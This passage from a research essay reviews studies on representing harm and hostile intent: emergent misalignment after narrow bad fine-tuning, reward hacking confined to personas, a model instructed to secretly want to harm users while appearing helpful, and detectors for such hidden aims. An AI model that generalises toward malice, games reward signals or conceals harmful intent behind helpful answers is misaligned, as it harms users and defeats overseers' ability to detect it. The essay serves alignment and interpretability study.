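The explanation then depends on why the features are close together. If crowding put them there by chance, different networks should have different neighbours, and the effects of training on bad medical advice might spread to crime in one network and to bad poetry in another. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues reproduced their result in two more models, an older Qwen and a Gemma, so broad misalignment isn't an accident of one network's layout. If the features are close because they occur in similar texts or have similar consequences,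 their closeness groups them, though more loosely than a single direction for harm would. Misbehaviour should then spread more to near neighbours than to distant ones.

### Why good behaviour seems to spread less

A few thousand examples of bad code can make a model broadly malicious, but alignment training "often generalizes poorly", according to Jack Lindsey of Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). Lindsey reports that efforts to shape the character of Anthropic's model Claude often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

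Part of this asymmetry arises because people call bad behaviour general if it appears even occasionally on each subject, but expect good behaviour nearly every time. Betley and colleagues' model counted as broadly misaligned although only 6% of its answers to the 48 questions met their definition of misaligned. Alignment training that left 6% of answers malicious would count as a failure.

Narrow good training can also have broad effects under the right conditions. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on secure code after insecure code had misaligned it. About 120 examples reduced its misaligned answers to 0.1%, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced them to 0.5%. But this training undid a recent change, and restoring a model's earlier character is a different task from making it better than it has ever been.

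The content of the examples may matter too. A tuned model would probably have given a helpful, accurate answer anyway, so training on one changes little. Deliberately bad advice is surprising, and the model can fit it better by changing how it represents the speaker. Nadaf calls this the inference account. It suggests that training on good examples should generalize more broadly when they reveal more about the character behind them.

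*Teaching Claude Why* (2026), from Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, offers some support. When researchers trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, the models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on cases that closely resembled the test also improved results on the test, but not in separate audits. Training on advice may have affected more than the behaviour in the examples because advice usually includes reasons.

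How far the effects of training spread also depends on the role a model is playing when it learns. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes models trained under a prefix that gave them a persona, such as "Playful Mentor" or "Competitor". Some of these models were first trained on 8,000 ordinary web texts to respond under the prefix as they would without it. In all nine conditions, what they learned later then spread further beyond the persona. Under "Competitor", the measure of how closely reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) stayed confined to the persona fell from 34.6 points to 2.0. Behaviour therefore seems to spread most when a model learns it in a role close to its default character. This could explain some of the asymmetry if researchers usually train bad behaviour into the default character and good behaviour in special settings.

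## Recognising that an agent means harm

Most of the experiments so far used text, where someone with a harmful aim usually mentions something dangerous as well. A film of moving shapes contains no dangerous words, so a viewer who sees hostility in it must infer it from what the shapes do. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel made a short film of two triangles and a circle moving in and around a box. People who watch it tend to describe a story, usually one in which the big triangle is a bully. Such scenes isolate one of the four meanings of "harm", hostility in an agent.

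### Helpers and hinderers

Infants may make similar judgments before they can talk. *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants* (Hamlin, 2015) describes a 2007 experiment in which a puppet tried and failed to climb a steep hill. A second puppet bumped the climber up the hill, and a third bumped it down. Infants aged 6 and 10 months then tended to reach for the helper.

*Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* (2012) offers the simpler explanation that infants were reacting to conspicuous movements in the show. For example, the climber bounced, and infants may have liked whichever puppet they associated with bouncing. This is the same kind of problem as the full stops in AdvBench. Hamlin later tested bouncing against social cues and concluded that the infants' preference depended on the climber looking towards its goal.

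Attempts to repeat the original result have gone less well. In *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020) took advice from Hamlin on the procedure, and exactly half of their 32 infants reached for the helper. A much larger replication across many laboratories, *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, also found evidence against the preference in the hill experiment.

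The preference does appear in some other experiments. In *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (Woo, Tsang and Hamlin, 2026), infants looked longer at a puppet that always returned another puppet's lost ball than at one that always took the ball away. But when one of the two acted out of character one time in five, infants showed no reliable preference for the more helpful puppet if the odd act came first, and the results were mixed if it came last. Woo and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis that found a robust overall preference even with the failed replications included.

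The evidence that infants can tell helpers from hinderers is too mixed to rely on heavily. If they reliably could, this would be good evidence that the distinction doesn't depend on language or moral teaching, as the natural abstraction hypothesis would suggest. Adults agree closely about scenes of helping and hindering, so their judgements are a useful standard for testing machines.

### Learning the pattern or simulating the agents

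Researchers have built two different kinds of model to match adult judgments. In *Relational visual representations underlie human social interaction recognition*, Malik and Isik (2023) trained a neural network to recognise friends and foes from visual relations. Their films came from PHASE, a collection of 500 computer-generated animations in the style of Heider and Simmel. In each, two agents move around a walled space with two objects they can push or carry.

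Their network, SocialGNN, turns every frame into a graph. The agents and objects are the nodes, and each node has a list of numbers for its position, speed, angle, size and type. Two nodes share an edge if they are touching. For nodes i and j with features xᵢ and xⱼ, the network computes

$$e_{ij} = W\,[x_i,\, x_j,\, c] + b$$

where c gives the positions of walls and landmarks, and W and b are learned. A second component combines these edge values over time, and a linear classifier labels the whole film friendly, neutral or adversarial. A similar network without the graph did worse, even when Malik and Isik told it which things were touching. SocialGNN also did worse without the edges between agents and objects, so it relied partly on what the agents did to things and not only on what they did to each other.

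The rival model, SIMPLE, starts from a guess about what each agent wants, how strong it is and whether it wants the other to succeed. It then simulates what would happen, using a planner to choose the agents' actions and a physics engine to work out the results. If sₜ is the real scene at time t and ŝₜ the simulated one, the probability of a guess h is

$$P(h \mid s) \propto P(h)\, e^{-\beta \sum_t \lVert s_t - \hat{s}_t(h) \rVert}$$

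Suppose two agents hold the same ball and it creeps to the left. If both wanted it on the left, it should move fast, so a simulation of that guess might differ from the film by a total of 100 units. A simulation in which they pull in opposite directions and one is slightly stronger might differ by only 40. With β = 0.05, the value SIMPLE uses, the film is e³, or about 20, times more likely under the second guess than under the first. If the two guesses were equally likely beforehand, the second now has a probability of about 95%.

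*Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics* (Ying, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared SIMPLE with an extended SocialGNN that also predicted the agents' goals. The table combines its results with the earlier ones.

| Measure | SocialGNN | SIMPLE |
|---|---|---|
| Match with people's judgments, familiar kinds of scene (2023) | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Match with people's judgments, new scenes (2023) | 0.51 | 0.51 |
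| Correlation with people on friend or foe (2026) | below 0.6 | 0.78 |
| Friend-or-foe accuracy when agents compete for an object (2026) | 0% | 91% |

The 2023 figures measure whether a model and people treat the same pairs of films as similar. SocialGNN matched people better than SIMPLE on familiar kinds of scene, and the two tied on 100 films with new layouts and goals. On those 100 films, SIMPLE predicted people's labels more accurately but used thousands of times as much computing power. In 2026, SIMPLE was clearly ahead.

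A model based on visual relations can fail on the competing scenes because two agents dragging a ball in opposite directions stay attached to it and move together, much like two agents carrying it. SocialGNN misclassified these tugs-of-war as cooperation. SIMPLE could detect that the jerky motion didn't fit a shared destination, but it identified the exact goals only 59% of the time, compared with 76% for people. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro also did poorly on competing scenes, but much stronger models have appeared since.

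The test strongly favoured SIMPLE, however, because the PHASE films came from the same kind of planner and physics engine that SIMPLE uses to interpret them. Ying and colleagues also made films in which people controlled the agents by hand, and viewers found these about as lifelike as the generated ones, but the comparison between models used only generated films. A model that had to learn the physics and the agents' way of planning might generalise much less well.

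Neither result shows a network learning a concept of hostility by itself. Malik and Isik trained SocialGNN on people's labels, and SIMPLE has that concept built in, as a number that is negative when one agent works against the other's goal.

That number is a useful definition because it doesn't involve a dangerous topic or a moral norm. A guard who blocks a thief would get a negative value, and so would a thief who blocks a guard. But viewers use "adversarial" more broadly. In 296 of the films in the 2023 study, the agents' goals had nothing to do with each other's success, yet most viewers called 120 of these films adversarial and 80 friendly. Two agents who want to move the same ball to different corners are rivals, but neither has to wish the other harm. Ying and colleagues count such rivals as adversarial, so a high score on their test shows that a model recognises conflict, which doesn't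 always involve hostility.

### What vision networks miss

Real people also reveal a good deal through how they stand. *Simple 3D Pose Features Support Human and Machine Social Scene Understanding* (Qin and Isik, 2026) tested how well 351 vision networks could predict viewers' ratings of silent three-second clips of two people. The networks predicted ratings of the size of the space well, but did worse on whether the people were facing each other, communicating or acting together.

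Qin and Isik then reduced each clip to 12 numbers giving each person's position and facing direction in three dimensions. These predicted viewers' ratings almost as well as a full 270-number description of both bodies, which had outperformed 99% of the networks on facing and 98% on physical interaction. Only the advantage on facing was statistically significant, since the test set had just 47 clips. Adding the 12 numbers to the networks' activations raised the average correlation with the ratings by 0.29 for facing and 0.15 for communicating. Two-dimensional positions and directions did much worse.

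A vision network can therefore recognise people and objects without making their spatial relations easy to read, and a linear probe for hostility could fail for that reason alone. But the ratings in this study don't measure hostility. "Physical interaction" covers both dancing and fighting, and Qin and Isik say that recognising motives and intentions probably requires more than position and direction.

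### When "intentional" already includes a moral judgment

An agent can cause harm that it foresees but does not want. The philosopher Joshua Knobe found that people are more likely to call a foreseen side effect intentional if it is bad than if it is good, even when the agent cares equally little about either. *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli, 2025) tested whether language models do the same.

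In one scenario, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline. He knows it will kill babies and doesn't care about its effect on them. The model rates from 0 to 10 whether Bill caused the deaths intentionally. Forty scenarios have harmful side effects and 40 have beneficial ones. The table shows how much higher the average rating was for the harmful scenarios than for the beneficial ones.

| Model | Base model | Tuned model |
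|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | −0.05 | 1.70 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | −0.09 | 3.08 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 0.06 | 1.67 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.24 | 1.60 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 0.51 | 3.83 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 0.39 | 6.07 |

In an earlier experiment with 22 people and 20 of the scenarios, the human gap was 3.15. The effect appears mainly during fine-tuning, and in the largest Gemma model it becomes almost twice as strong as in people. Raimondi and colleagues suggest that pretraining teaches a model to predict many inconsistent opinions, while fine-tuning rewards consistent judgments that people approve of. In their view, this brings out an asymmetry that was already latent in the pretraining text.

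Alternatively, the base models may have been bad at the task. Their average ratings lay between about 3.5 and 5.6 whatever the side effect, as might happen if the models mostly answered at random. All 80 scenarios concern side effects, so the experiment can't show whether a base model would rate a planned killing as more intentional than an accident.

Raimondi and colleagues also tried to locate the effect within the model. They ran a scenario through the base model, copied its activations at one layer into the same layer of the tuned model, and let the tuned model finish processing the scenario. With the best choice of layer, the gap fell to 0.00 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama and Mistral, and to 0.03 in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma. They conclude that the bias is in a few middle and late layers.

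The experiment shows that the later tuned layers don't produce the effect by themselves, but not that layer 15 contains it. Replacing all the activations at layer 15 discards everything the tuned model computed in layers 1 to 15, leaving a hybrid of the base model's first half and the tuned model's second half. The patch also undid other effects of tuning. Mistral's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell from 0.56 to 0.46, close to the base model's 0.43. A gap of zero could mean either that the hybrid judges intention without moral bias or that it gives every scenario about the same rating.

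The Knobe effect matters here because researchers often rely on people to label harmful intent. If people call a side effect more intentional when it is bad, their labels partly reflect the outcome, even when the agent's wishes and knowledge are the same. A probe could match these labels perfectly while detecting bad outcomes as well as bad aims. Rewording the label wouldn't solve this if the ordinary concept of intention is partly moral. It would probably help to ask annotators separately whether the agent wanted the outcome, whether the agent expected it, and whether it was bad.

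If the natural abstraction hypothesis is right, different learners should form similar representations of what Bill wants and expects, because these help to predict his actions. But they should learn the moral part of "intentional" from people. The results loosely fit this, because the gap grew after training on human preferences and its size varied a lot between models.

### Detecting an aim that never shows

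An agent can also have a hostile aim without acting on it. In *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss*, Amram (2026) used hidden instructions to tell a tuned OLMo model that it secretly wanted to harm the user but had no opportunity to, so it should act helpful, harmless and honest. The model then answered 300 everyday dilemmas, such as what to do when a cashier gives too much change. Amram removed answers that contained telltale words or that another copy of OLMo judged harmful or odd.

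Amram's detector is the OLMo base model, with no training and no probe. It reads a description of an assistant, then the question q, and computes how probable the answer x would be. Comparing two descriptions A and B gives the score

$$\Lambda(x) = \log P(x \mid A, q) - \log P(x \mid B, q)$$

If A describes an assistant that secretly wants to harm the user and B an ordinary one, a positive score favours the hostile assistant. One answer carries very little information, so Amram added the scores of 30. If the scores are independent and follow bell curves of equal width, adding k of them should raise the AUROC to

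$$\text{AUROC}_k = \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{k}\;\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC}_1)\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The AUROC for one answer was 0.62, so the formula predicts 0.95 for 30, and Amram measured 0.94. By contrast, when Amram showed the tuned OLMo model the two possible instructions and asked which had produced each answer, it scored 0.36. GPT-4.1 scored 0.48.

The detector could have reached 0.94 by picking up on secrecy instead of malice, because only the hostile assistant had secret instructions. A better test compares an assistant that secretly means harm with one that secretly wants to become the user's closest friend. The table shows the AUROCs for telling these two apart on 30 answers. Amram repeated the experiment with Qwen models, so each column uses a base model to read answers from its own family.

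| Descriptions given to the base model | OLMo | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Wants to harm the user, or to be the user's friend | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Hidden harmful intention, or hidden benevolent one | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| The same, in a shorter wording | 0.61 | 0.88 |

The first row shows that the answers carry some trace of the particular secret. The other rows test whether the base model connects that trace with harm in general, which is harder. Anyone who noticed a desire to hurt the user should also recognise it as a harmful intention, but the OLMo base model was close to chance on this. In the first row, it may have relied on a writing style that it associates with the more specific description. The Qwen base model did considerably better on the harder test.

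When Amram instead used the tuned OLMo model's probabilities, with the general descriptions as hidden instructions, the AUROC was 0.97. That model had an advantage because it had written the answers, but the result suggests that "harm the user" and "a harmful intention" affect its writing in similar ways.

Some of the signal also carries over between separately trained models. With the specific descriptions, the Qwen base model distinguished OLMo's secretly harmful answers from its secretly friendly ones with an AUROC of 0.77. When the OLMo base model judged Qwen's answers, the AUROC was 0.68, with a wide margin of error. Amram suggests that both families associate similar styles with similar characters because they learned from similar text, which would explain this convergence.

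It is also debatable whether the OLMo model had any intention. When Amram gave it easy chances to do harm, its answers were harmful 5.8% of the time, the same rate as without the secret instructions. The base model may therefore have detected the influence of a sentence about harm rather than a plan.

### Training classifiers on stated intents

For safety classifiers, the practical problem is that the person writing a request may disguise its purpose. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) had annotators give each of 1,275 prompts a harm label and a one-sentence description of what the user was trying to get. The researchers chose prompts on which other classifiers were uncertain, many of them with fictional cover stories.

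People found these prompts difficult too. Annotators labelling them harmful or safe had a Cohen's kappa of 0.55, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If each annotator called half the prompts harmful, they would have agreed on about 78% of them. So many of these prompts may have no settled answer for a classifier to learn.

Training a Llama model to write the intent before the label still helped, giving an F1 score of 0.750 on validation data, compared with 0.668 for a model trained on the label alone. In a later experiment, Ferrao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models to reason about a prompt, state the intent and give a label. Rewarding only correct labels gave an average F1 of 0.818 on five other test collections. Also rewarding faithful statements of intent raised the average to 0.836, slightly above the best of the other classifiers they tested.

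It is less clear whether the models learned to recognise intent in the ordinary sense. Annotators were instructed to describe the output the user wanted and not to guess at motives beyond the text. In one example, the user asks for an insult for someone with a hairy back, and the annotated intent is to get ways to insult someone. This annotation summarises the request and would be the same for a bully and for a comedian writing about their own back. Summarising a long, misleading prompt probably makes it easier to classify, whether or not the summary describes intent. Training a model to write a neutral one-sentence summary before the label would test this.

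The errors show that a model can also describe a user's intent without using it to judge the request. In some harmless chatbot conversations, two of the trained models gave nearly identical descriptions of what the user wanted, but the simpler one flagged the request as harmful and the other didn't. Ferrao and colleagues think alarming keywords outweighed the intent in the simpler model's verdict. On disguised harmful prompts, that model more often misidentified the intent itself, taking the cover story for the user's real aim.

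### Holding the topic fixed

Few experiments on requests change only the person's intent while keeping the topic and likely outcome the same. Llorente-Saguer's study of "harmful intent" did not do this. Schwarz used 70 pairs of requests matched by topic, but the harmful and legitimate requests also asked for different things. Ferrao and colleagues chose prompts whose wording often conflicts with their aim, but did not pair them.

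Amram's experiment controls the topic much better, because the hostile and friendly assistants answer the same harmless questions, but the aim makes no visible difference to what the assistant does. The animated shapes involve no dangerous topic, and their aims affect everything they do. However, rivals count as enemies under the usual labels, and changing a shape's aim also changes how it moves.

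None of these studies tests whether a network represents a hostile person in a request and a hostile shape on a screen in the same way. The materials for such a test mostly exist. When Ying and colleagues asked viewers to describe the PHASE films, the possible labels included chasing, attacking, bullying and playing a game of tag. A researcher could fit a harmfulness direction on written requests in a model that also accepts video, then check whether it scores films of attacks higher than films of tag with similar speeds and amounts of contact. Neither kind of film contains a dangerous topic, so a direction that detects only such topics could not separate them.
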